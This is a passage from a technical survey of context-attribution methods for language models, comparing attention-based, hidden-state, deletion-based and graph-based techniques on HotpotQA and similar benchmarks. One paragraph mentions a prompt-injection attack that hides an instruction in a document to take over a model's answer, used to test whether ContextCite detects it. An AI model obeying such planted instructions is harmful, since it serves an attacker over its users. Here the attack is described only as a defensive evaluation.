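Most of the decline occurs between one and two hops and between four and five. Basu and colleagues warn that the groups differ in size, especially above two hops, but they don't report how many questions each group contains. The drop at five hops could therefore rest on a few examples. Most HotpotQA questions need only two paragraphs, so the higher hop counts probably refer to supporting sentences.

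F1 can also fall with more hops even if the head is just as accurate. A method that returns one correct sentence scores 0.67 if the annotators marked two and 0.33 if they marked five. Basu and colleagues suggest that using multi-hop questions to choose the head would help, but they didn't test this.

Answers to yes/no questions were much harder to attribute. When the model could answer a comparison question only with "Yes" or "No", F1 was 0.14. When it also wrote out supporting facts, F1 rose to 0.48. The word "yes" doesn't appear in the evidence, so a head that locates copied words can't trace it. Longer answers contain names and dates that the head can trace, but the attribution then covers the explanation, which may be based on different passages from the ones that led to the "yes".

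### A high weight when the answer comes from memory

The contexts in which a dash replaces the answer are the most informative about faithfulness. When the Vinson Massif passage reads "Located in —", the model answers "Antarctica" from memory, but the chosen head still puts a high weight on the dash. AttnAttrib would therefore cite that sentence even though the answer isn't in it and didn't come from it.

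The head finds where an answer should be, whether or not the model's answer comes from there. In the earlier question about the capital of Germany, it would probably find "Berlin" in the document even if the model had answered from training, and the peak in attention would not show this.

Further experiments suggest that the model locates the position in the context but other components determine the answer. When Basu and colleagues multiplied the attention scores at that position by ten in three layers, the models answered 92% of these questions with the context's token. When they instead disabled components associated with memory, the figure was 68%. A dash is an unusual substitute for an answer, so the head might behave differently when a model ignores a normal sentence. Even so, a peak in this head's attention is not enough evidence that a passage influenced the answer.

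Adding the passages AttnAttrib identified to the prompt as a hint improved accuracy by up to 9%, because the models relied more on the context.

### AT2: learning how much to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry keep all the heads and learn how much each one should count. Their method is called Attribution with Attention, or AT2. For an answer $Y$ and a source $s$, let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the total weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the tokens of $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens. The score of the source is

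$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, this is the same as ranking sources by average attention. In the ten-head example, suppose that AT2 learns a coefficient of 1 for the useful head and 0.05 for each of the others. S1 then scores about 0.62 and S4 scores 0.19, so the right sentence comes first.

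The researchers fit the coefficients using ablation. For each of 2,000 training examples, they masked a random half of the context 32 times and recorded the probability of the model's original answer each time. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the unmasked sources tracked this probability as closely as possible.

Training AT2 takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, but each later attribution takes less than half as long as one run, even if AT2 has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite, which learns a new set of scores for each answer, needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar results. By that count, AT2 uses less compute in total after about 2,000 answers.

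Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to three question sets, including HotpotQA, and on summaries of news articles. On both the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients and came close to ContextCite run with many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the test task.

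These tests include paraphrase because the models wrote their answers and summaries freely. But the researchers didn't separate reworded sentences from copied ones or report results by number of hops. Both measures also test whether the context influenced the answer, not whether it supports the answer.

Tests on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, give some indirect evidence. The researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and had the models answer again. The new answers were better than those from the full context, and better than those from passages chosen by ContextCite with 32 ablations or by average attention. This suggests that AT2 often kept the evidence the answer needed. But removing distracting passages can also improve answers by itself, and some HotpotQA questions can be answered from a single passage.

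AT2 has limitations that more training wouldn't remove:

- It gives each source a separate score, so it can't represent sources that matter only in combination. If the northern-coast answer requires S1, S2 and S3, removing S2 makes a difference only when the other two are present.
- Attention reflects all the tokens that the model is considering. If it gives "Varga" a probability of 0.5 and another designer 0.4, the heads probably read the evidence for both, and AT2 may credit both.
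- Each head has one coefficient for every answer, but what a head contributes can change from token to token, as the "Yuki" example shows.

### Attributing an answer to the model's own reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning, or "thoughts", before they answer. The final answer is often a condensed version of these thoughts, so a user may want to know which thoughts the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry call this *thought attribution*. The method is the same, except that the sources include sentences or tokens from the thoughts as well as any context.

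They tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on DROP, which asks for reasoning over short passages, and on survey questions about global issues. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients on both measures, and performed about as well as learning a new set of scores for each answer. In one example, the model answered that religious freedom is very important because of three social benefits. AT2 gave high scores to a sentence in the model's reasoning that listed the same three benefits in almost the same words.

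The example shows why reasoning complicates context attribution, although not every link is this close to copying. Suppose the model compares three field goals in its thoughts and concludes that the shortest was 21 yards. The final answer can then take "21" from the thoughts, so masking the original sentence but not the thoughts may have little effect. AT2 would give the article little credit even though the number came from it. Tracing the number back to the article requires a further step, from the thoughts to the context.

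### Adding the rest of the sentence

Like hidden states, attention weights are limited because a model that generates text from left to right can't use words it hasn't reached yet. Ding, Luo and colleagues address this in both cases by adding the scores of related words that a parser finds in the sentence.

Their attention method averages attention weights across the heads of one layer, just above the middle of the model. For each answer token, it keeps only the two context tokens with the highest weights, then discards any with no other selected token nearby. This removes most attention sinks. The table compares the method's accuracy on copied spans with that of matching hidden states token by token.

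| Signal and words used | QuoteSum, Qwen2 | QuoteSum, Llama 2 | Verifiability-Granular, Qwen2 | Verifiability-Granular, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, span only | 80.0% | 80.1% | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Attention, span only | 79.4% | 81.3% | 70.9% | 66.7% |
| Hidden states, plus related words | 89.4% | 88.6% | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| Attention, plus related words | 93.3% | 94.0% | 84.6% | 78.2% |
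| Attention, plus whole sentence | 92.5% | 93.2% | 79.9% | 76.1% |

Neither attention nor similarity has a consistent lead without the extra words. Adding them puts attention 4 to 5 points ahead on QuoteSum, while each leads in some comparisons on Verifiability-Granular. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra words. The parser makes little difference on QuoteSum, where adding the whole sentence works almost as well. It helps more on Verifiability-Granular, where the method has to choose between single sentences.

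Plain attention, averaged within one layer, was also worse than similarity at finding influential passages, even though attention is part of the mechanism that produces the answer. For Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, deleting the passage picked using attention lowered the log-probability of the span by 4.08, compared with 5.85 for the original form of hidden-state matching. Adding the related words to hidden-state matching increased the drop to 6.17, close to the maximum of 6.41.

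As with hidden states, the attention weights don't have to come from the model that wrote the answer. Using Llama 2's attention to attribute Qwen2's answers gave a drop of 6.18, about the same as using Qwen2's own. This would be surprising if the weights reflected how a particular model reached its answer.

### MultAttnAttrib: selected heads for text and images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) extends head selection to long documents that contain images. It chooses the heads using 90 questions with known evidence. For each question, it replaces the evidence with material from another document and measures how much each head's attention to that position falls. A large fall means the head responds to the content of the evidence, not just its position.

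The researchers call this a causal test, but it is weaker than the patching behind AttnAttrib. It changes the input and measures the effect on the head, so it can't show that the answer depends on the head. Patching tests that dependence directly by changing a head's output and measuring the effect on the answer. After the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, about 80% of heads scored below 0.1 and fewer than 2% scored above 0.6.

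The method averages attention over the selected heads, scores windows of text and whole images, and cites those above a threshold set on the same 90 questions. For evidence in text, it reached an F1 of 0.596, compared with 0.485 for prompting the same Qwen model for citations. It found much more of the evidence (recall of 0.621 against 0.382), but a larger share of what it cited was irrelevant (precision of 0.572 against 0.666).

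Prompting GPT-5.4 with the text and images also gave an F1 of 0.596. A search step that first narrowed the document to a few passages raised the attention method to 0.665 and GPT-5.4 to 0.806, or to 0.888 when captions replaced the images. Reading attention from a smaller model is therefore a low-compute option for text, but not the most accurate one.

The model that wrote the reference answers could paraphrase, so this test goes beyond exact copying, but the researchers didn't measure how much of each answer was reworded. Each text answer also came from a single paragraph, so the text results don't cover answers that combine evidence from several places.

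### Which tests went beyond copied text?

| Test | Type of answer | Compared with hidden-state matching? |
|---|---|---|
| AttnAttrib, short answers and extracts | Copied | No |
| AttnAttrib, yes/no questions | One word that isn't in the evidence, or an answer with supporting facts | No |
| AT2, answers and summaries | Freely written, with some paraphrase | No |
| AT2, reasoning | Condensed from the model's thoughts | No |
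| Attention with parsing, QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular | Copied | Yes |
| Attention with parsing, translated answers | Chinese answers with English sources | Yes |
| Attention without parsing, ASQA and ELI5 | Freely written | Yes |
| MultAttnAttrib, text questions | Paraphrase allowed | No |

The translated answers are the clearest test of attribution without shared wording. Ding, Luo and colleagues translated the answers from QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular into Chinese, piece by piece, and left the sources in English. The answers and sources then shared almost no words, apart from numbers and perhaps some names.

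On QuoteSum, attention alone found the right passage for 76.0% of the spans and hidden-state matching for 76.1%. On Verifiability-Granular, attention led 65.3% to 61.6%, but with so few examples this could be chance. Translation had lowered both methods' scores by only 3 to 6 points. Adding related words raised attention's scores to 87.0% on QuoteSum and 72.5% on Verifiability-Granular, but the researchers didn't try this with hidden states on the translated answers. Since the extra words had helped both methods on the English answers, this gain doesn't show that attention is better at handling different wording.

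Attention's advantage is much clearer on the freely written answers to ASQA and ELI5. For Qwen2, attention reached an F1 of 56.1 on ASQA and 33.6 on ELI5, compared with 29.8 and 23.4 for hidden-state matching. For Llama 2, it reached 57.0 and 27.5, compared with 27.1 and 17.0. Attention also beat the models' own citations for both models on both datasets.

Part of this lead may come from how the researchers used the two signals. They traced attention token by token but averaged the hidden states over the whole sentence, which can hide the separate sources when a sentence draws on several documents. They also used different rules for each signal to decide how many documents to cite. Matching hidden states token by token on the same answers would show how much of the lead is due to attention itself.

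## What does removing parts of the context reveal?

Removing a source and running the model again shows whether the answer depends on that source. The test doesn't compare wording, so in principle it can trace a paraphrase as well as a quotation. But sources can depend on each other or repeat each other, and a method that gives each source a single score often can't distinguish these cases. Methods that can distinguish them need many more runs of the model.

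### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes each source in turn and scores it by the fall in the answer's log-probability, which is the top-k drop for a single source. For a context with $d$ sources, this takes $d+1$ runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each deletion. In the HotpotQA questions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled, the context had 42 sentences on average, so scoring every sentence would take about 43 runs. In TyDi QA, where each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, the average was 166 sentences and the longest article had 872.

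Leave-one-out removes only one source per run, so its scores are easy to interpret. But it doesn't measure what happens when two sources are missing at once.

### ContextCite: learning from random deletions

ContextCite deletes many sources at once. In each run, every source has a 50% chance of staying in the context, and ContextCite records the probability of the original answer given the remaining sources. After $n$ runs, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources were present.

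Let $v_i$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the sources kept in run $i$, and let $f(v_i)$ be the resulting probability of the answer. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a linear prediction can go outside that range. ContextCite therefore predicts the *logit* of the probability,

$$g(v)=\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)},$$

which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 2.2 and 0.1 into about −2.2. It chooses a constant $b$ and a weight $w_j$ for each source to minimise

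$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i)-b-w\cdot v_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

The squared terms measure the prediction error. The sum of absolute weights is a penalty, known as LASSO, that pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero. The weight $w_j$ is the score of source $j$ and estimates how much including that source raises the logit.

The penalty lets ContextCite work with fewer runs than there are sources, where ordinary regression has no unique solution. In one example, it scored 98 sentences with 32 runs, and only two of the sentences had much effect on the answer. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 to 256 runs. They estimate that 32 runs take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the runs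 can happen in parallel and be reused to score every sentence of the answer.

### Results by dataset

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and sentence similarity. On TyDi QA and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat all four on the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. More runs could improve it. With single words as sources, it still performed about as well as the other methods, but its predictions were less accurate. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

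The ranking was the same on HotpotQA, where the answer usually needs facts from two articles. One question was which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B answered Steven Wilson, and the four sentences with the highest scores, between 1.46 and 1.82, came from the articles about Wilson and the album, two from each. Llama-3-70B gave almost the same answer, but its top four scores ranged from 7.96, for the sentence with the album's release date, to 2.93, for the one about its Grammy nomination. The sentence that mentions King Crimson came second, with 5.17. The same text can therefore influence models differently, although some of the variation may come from the random deletions.

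Llama-3-8B also answered HotpotQA questions more accurately when it was given only the articles containing ContextCite's top sentences. Removing the other articles can help when the model found the right sentence but misread it among the distractions, but not when it relied on the wrong sentence, since that sentence stays in.

In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), Pan, Murugesan and colleagues tested ContextCite with 40 runs on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much the answer's log-probability per token fell, on average, when they removed ContextCite's top sentences or random sentences.

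| Dataset | Top sentence | One random sentence | Top five sentences | Five random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.429 | 0.024 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| TyDi QA | 0.429 | 0.069 | 0.631 | 0.373 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 0.358 | 0.073 | 1.025 | 0.389 |

A fall of 0.429 means that a typical token lost about 35% of its probability. On both question sets, removing the top sentence alone had about two thirds of the effect of removing all five, compared with about one third for summaries, which draw on more of the text. The HotpotQA result is consistent with answers needing two facts, so that losing either spoils them, but also with the model being able to answer many of the questions from one sentence.

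Planted instructions can test an attribution method because their influence on the answer is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used an attack that hides an instruction in a document to take over the model's answer. The attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 cases, and ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90 of them. A search for supporting evidence isn't designed to find such an instruction.

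### Why shared wording doesn't matter

Leave-one-out and ContextCite treat each source as either present or absent. If the model answers "Ines Varga drew up the plans", deleting S1 should lower the probability of "Ines Varga" even though S1 has "designed" instead of "drew up". S2 can get credit for the northern-coast answer despite sharing no words with it.

The advantage is clearer with one-word answers. Attention-based attribution did badly on yes/no questions because "yes" doesn't appear in the evidence. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the question is whether *Dictyosperma* and *Huernia* are both described as a genus. Their method, which also removes sentences, gave its two highest scores to the two sentences annotators had marked.

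In practice, wording can still affect the scores. The methods measure the probability of one exact answer, so a source can receive a score even if it only affects the choice between "designed" and "drew up". Deleting a sentence can also leave a later "he" or "she" referring to the wrong person.

The published tests include freely written summaries, but none compares copied and paraphrased versions of the same answer. The claim that paraphrase does not harm attribution is therefore inferred from how the methods work.

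### Joint need and redundancy

Suppose that only two sources, A and B, bear on an answer. Under *joint need*, the model has to see both. For example, the question might ask where the bridge's designer was born, with A naming the designer and B giving her birthplace. Under *redundancy*, either source is enough. This would happen if the question asked for the designer's name and both sources gave it.

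| | Joint need | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with A only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability with B only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each source | 0.8 | 0 |
| Linear weight of each source | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores here use plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. Leave-one-out compares the top row with the two rows below it. Under joint need, deleting A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so A scores 0.8. Under redundancy, deleting A doesn't change the probability, so A scores 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence.

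Uniform random deletions produce the four combinations equally often. The linear weight of A is then the average probability with A minus the average without it:

$$\text{joint need: }\frac{0.9+0.1}{2}-\frac{0.1+0.1}{2}=0.4,\qquad \text{redundancy: }\frac{0.9+0.9}{2}-\frac{0.9+0.1}{2}=0.4.$$

B gets the same weight by symmetry. The two fits differ only in the constant, which is −0.1 for joint need and 0.3 for redundancy. The constant is not part of any source's score, so a reader who sees 0.4 for both sources can't tell whether to check both or just one.

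ContextCite fits the logit, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each weight is about 2.2 in both cases and the LASSO penalty lowers them all by the same amount.

Longer chains make the weights smaller. Each of three sources gets a weight of 0.2 if the answer needs all three, and also if any one of them is enough. Only one random deletion in eight keeps all three, so about four of ContextCite's 32 runs would include all the evidence.

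Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding out some deletions to check whether the fitted model predicts them. The linear fit explains two thirds of the variation in each worked case, so this check would reveal a problem but not which one it is.

A source with a high ContextCite score and a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the context. If there are two leading sources, a user can also run the model with both, with each alone, and with neither, leaving the rest of the context in place.

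### SPEX and ProxySPEX: scoring groups of sources

To tell the cases apart, a method has to measure the *interaction* between sources, which is the effect of having both beyond the sum of their separate effects. If $f$ is the probability with the listed sources present, the interaction is

$$I_{AB}=f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\text{neither}).$$

Joint need gives $0.9-0.1-0.1+0.1=0.8$, while redundancy gives $0.9-0.9-0.9+0.1=-0.8$. A positive interaction means that the sources work together, and a negative one that they overlap.

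The obstacle is the number of possible groups. A context of 42 sentences has 861 pairs, 11,480 triples and more than four trillion groups of all sizes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, get around this by assuming that only a few groups matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $S$ is the set of sources present. This is a Fourier transform for functions of on/off switches. In the worked cases, the coefficient for the pair is 0.2 under joint need and −0.2 under redundancy, while the coefficients for A and B alone are the same in both.

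SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every group of sources. Its pattern of deletions comes from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver work out which bits of a message arrived wrong. SPEX similarly works out which group of sources caused a change in the output by tracking how the output changes across a planned series of deletions.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how much of the variation in the answer's log-probability each method explained across new random deletions, with 1 being a perfect fit. The exhaustive methods in the table also score interactions, but they have to cover every group up to a fixed size.

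| Sentences in the context | SPEX | Best linear method | Best exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

Linear methods left about half or more of the variation unexplained in most groups, so interactions matter on this multi-hop data. But SPEX's lead fell from 0.49 in the shortest contexts to 0.10 in the longest. Some of the interactions may come from the test, because the researchers replaced hidden sentences with an "unknown" token instead of deleting them, and a model may react oddly to many such tokens.

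In one context of 128 sentences, the three sentences that annotators had marked formed SPEX's strongest three-way interaction. Across the dataset, SPEX also matched the annotations better than two exhaustive methods did, as measured by the average share of marked sentences in each of the ten strongest interactions. A single marked sentence scores 100% on this measure, so it doesn't test whether SPEX groups the right sentences together. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related problem that the annotations list pieces of evidence without recording how they combine.

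SPEX needs far more runs than ContextCite. At the setting used for the table, it needs 27,648 runs for a context of 42 sentences. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of sources has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually have strong effects too. The joint-need case has this pattern, since A, B and the pair all have coefficients of the same size.

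ProxySPEX randomly deletes parts of the context, records the model's output each time, and trains a set of decision trees to predict that output. Decision trees are good at building up from the effects of single sources to those of groups. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions between sources from the trees without running the language model again. On HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, removing the sentences ProxySPEX selected changed the output of Llama-3.1-8B more than removing those selected by a linear LASSO fit. With the same number of runs, the original SPEX did no better than the linear fit.

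The experiments used between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs for 100 sentences, which is still too many for routine use. Butler and colleagues also measured the regularity on film reviews and image captions, but not on HotpotQA. They found that the trees do worse when strong groups lack strong subgroups.

### MIRAGE: removing everything, then following gradients

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called MIRAGE. It removes the whole context once to find which words of the answer depend on it, then uses gradients to find which parts of the context those words depend on.

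For each answer token, MIRAGE compares the model's next-token probabilities with the context, $P_{\text{ctx}}$, and without it, $P_{\text{no}}$. The earlier part of the answer stays the same. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$m_i=\sum_{y}P_{\text{ctx}}(y)\ln\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no}}(y)}.$$

Suppose the answer is "The bridge was designed by Ines Varga". The model gives "Ines" a probability of 0.9 with the context and 0.01 without it. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 3.8. For "by", removing the context might only lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.9, a divergence of about 0.02. MIRAGE keeps tokens whose divergence is above a threshold, so it would attribute "Ines" and ignore "by".

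It then finds the token $y_i'$ that the model would have produced at that point without the context, perhaps another first name. With the context back in place, it computes how sensitive the gap between the two tokens' probabilities is to each context token $c_j$:

$$a_{ij}=\big\lVert\nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i)-p(y_i')\big)\big\rVert_2,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the vector that represents $c_j$ at the model's input. MIRAGE keeps the context tokens with the highest values, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. The whole procedure takes two ordinary runs plus one gradient computation for each selected answer token.

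Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human annotators on questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. The annotators had judged whether each document supported a particular model's answer. The researchers kept only the 1,144 test examples for which they could get that model to produce the same answer again, so MIRAGE examined the model that had written it.

| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
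|---|---|
| MIRAGE, threshold set on 142 labelled examples | 86.7% |
| MIRAGE, threshold set from each answer alone | 83.4% |
| Entailment model, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| Entailment model, original languages | 68.0% |

The entailment model had 11 billion parameters and was trained mostly on English, and its agreement fell to 34% on untranslated Bengali. MIRAGE did about equally well in all five languages. When MIRAGE kept the top three context tokens instead of the top 5%, its agreement fell to 84.8% with the labelled threshold and 79.0% without it.

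Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with the models' own citations on long English answers to ELI5 questions, with the entailment model as the judge. For Zephyr 7B's answers, MIRAGE had an F1 of 45.6 and the model's own citations had 30.6. For Llama 2 7B's answers, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0. The models had left more than half of their sentences uncited, and those sentences scored zero. The citations that MIRAGE added for Llama 2 were often wrong, and its precision was 26.2, compared with 37.9 for the model's own citations.

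Both experiments test support, although MIRAGE is meant to find influence. For example, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, but the document said that the code stops a siren that has already gone off. The entailment model classified the document as supporting the claim, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But the claim looks like a misreading of the document, and if so, a method for finding influence should have cited it.

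Removing the whole context avoids one weakness of leave-one-out. With two redundant sources, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when both are removed, so MIRAGE detects that the answer depends on the context. The gradients may still not divide the credit between them correctly, because they estimate the effect of a small change with everything else in place, and either source can make up for a change in the other.

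The threshold matters for answers from memory. A model that can recall Germany's capital gives "Berlin" a similar probability with or without the document, so MIRAGE should cite nothing. But without labelled examples, MIRAGE sets the threshold at one standard deviation above the average across the answer's tokens, so some token may pass it even if no part of the answer depends much on the context.

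### AttriBoT: approximating leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines four shortcuts to make leave-one-out computationally practical for large models, and tests them on HotpotQA with Llama 70B as the model to explain.

| Shortcut | Saving | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the computation for text before the deleted source | Half the computation in theory, 1.6 times faster in practice | Almost the same scores |
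| Score whole paragraphs first, then sentences in the best ones | Roughly the number of sentences per paragraph, for long contexts | Paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of their sentence scores |
| Use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer | Roughly the ratio of the models' sizes | Correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
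| Use the small model to discard sources, then rescore the rest with the large one | Similar, if few sources remain | The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those that mattered most to the large model |

Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, which is about 30 times faster than generating the answer. With a 300-fold speedup, agreement with HotpotQA's marked evidence fell by only 10%.

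The 0.97 correlation suggests that sentences within a HotpotQA paragraph mostly have separate effects. It is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning, because the two facts that a question combines usually come from different paragraphs. AttriBoT also has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, deleting just one of them has no effect, so the paragraph step may discard both.

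Another risk of using a smaller model is that it may lack a fact the large model learned in training. Its attributions will then include a source that the large model didn't need. The high correlations show that this problem doesn't dominate on HotpotQA, but it could matter more for well-known facts.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. They measure accuracy by how well a method recovers the sources with the highest leave-one-out scores. This comparison favours AttriBoT, because ContextCite estimates an average effect over many deletions.

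### Bandit search: choosing deletions as the results come in

ContextCite chooses its deletions at random, while CAMAB, a method by Pan and colleagues, uses the results so far to choose each one. CAMAB treats attribution as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines with a limited number of plays.

CAMAB estimates each source's weight and how uncertain that weight is. In each round, it draws a random guess for every weight from the current estimates, runs the model on the sources whose guesses are positive, and then updates the estimates. It includes sources that seem useful in most rounds and still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

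The table compares CAMAB with SHAP, an older method that estimates Shapley values from random deletions. It gives the average fall in log-probability per token after removing the top three HotpotQA sentences.

| Runs of the model | CAMAB | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

With 40 runs, ContextCite reached 0.591. CAMAB and SHAP had an advantage in this test because they fit the log-probability, which the test measures, while ContextCite fits the logit. These two quantities differ most when the answer's probability is high. CAMAB's lead over SHAP was large with 20 runs but disappeared by 100, so the adaptive search mainly helps when each run takes a lot of compute.

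CAMAB also agreed better with annotators than SHAP did. On 200 HotpotQA questions with 40 runs, its top sentence was part of the marked evidence 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for a random ranking. When each method returned as many sentences as the annotators had marked, the F1 scores were 0.62 for CAMAB, 0.51 for SHAP and 0.07 for the random ranking.

Like ContextCite, CAMAB fits a linear model, so its scores can't distinguish sources that are needed together from sources that are redundant. Pan and colleagues argue that CAMAB captures interactions indirectly, through a matrix that tracks how the estimated weights depend on each other. For the question about the two plants, the matrix showed a correlation of 0.18 between two sentences about *Huernia*. But CAMAB updates the matrix based only on which sources it tried together, not on how probable the answer was. A correlation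 may therefore reflect how the search selected sources rather than how the language model combined them.

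## Can attribution follow evidence through several reasoning steps?

Attribution can follow evidence through several steps if it treats each sentence the model writes as a possible source and then traces it back. This recovers sources that direct attribution misses and gives better results on deletion tests. It is harder to tell whether the recovered sources are the right ones, because current models can often answer a multi-hop question without every fact that annotators marked for it.

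### How a written step hides its sources

Direct attribution credits the context for an answer without counting influence that passes through text the model wrote before the answer. Suppose a user asks where the designer of the Alder Bridge came from. The model first writes "Varga was born in Lorn" and then "The designer of the Alder Bridge came from the northern coast". When it writes the second sentence, it can get Varga's birthplace from the first. Deleting S2 but keeping that first sentence may hardly change the answer's probability, so S2 gets little credit. AT2's thought attribution also leaves out this indirect influence.

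In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on a task where Qwen3-8B had to find several facts scattered through a long text. They compared correct answers the model gave immediately with correct answers it gave after reasoning. They attributed the answers with AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the model's layers. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% without reasoning to below 10% with it. This ranking left out the model's own tokens, so the fall shows that the credit reaching the input, besides being smaller, also went to the wrong tokens more often.

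### CAGE: passing credit back through the steps

Walker and Ewetz developed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to close this gap. CAGE builds a graph in which every sentence of the prompt and the response is a node. An arrow runs from each sentence to every later sentence of the response, weighted by how much the earlier sentence influenced the later one. CAGE computes these weights by applying an existing attribution method, such as sentence deletion or gradients, to every sentence the model wrote instead of only to the answer.

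Let $T_{ij}$ be the raw influence of sentence $j$ on generated sentence $i$. CAGE sets negative values to zero and divides each row by its total:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(T_{ik},0)}.$$

The weights behind each generated sentence now add up to 1. For the Alder Bridge, suppose that they are as follows.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: "Varga was born in Lorn" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
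| Answer: "… came from the northern coast" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The step depends on S1 as well as S2 because S1 identifies Varga as the person to look up. Direct attribution uses only the answer's direct links to the context, so it gives credit to S3 alone. CAGE also follows the path through the step and multiplies the weights along it, so S1 and S2 each get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. S3's weight stays at 0.2.

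A longer response can connect a source to the answer by many paths, and CAGE adds them all up:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Here $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with one sentence in between, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can influence only later ones. The answer's row of $Y$ gives the prompt sentences' scores, which always add up to 1. Each score is also the probability that a random walk ends at that sentence. The walk starts at the answer, repeatedly jumps back to an earlier sentence with a probability equal to that sentence's weight, and stops when it reaches the prompt.

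### Attribution coverage

To test whether credit reaches all the evidence, Walker and Ewetz defined *attribution coverage*. If $E$ is the set of evidence sentences and $r_j$ is the share of the total credit that sentence $j$ receives, then

$$\text{AC}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j\in E}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{2|E|}\le r_j\le\frac{3}{2|E|}\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each piece of evidence has to receive between half and one and a half times an equal share.

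The northern-coast answer has three pieces of evidence, so each should get between 1/6 and 1/2 of the credit. CAGE's scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 all fall in this range, so its coverage is 1. Direct attribution gives S3 all the credit, which puts all three scores outside the range. Its coverage is therefore 0, even though S3 is part of the evidence.

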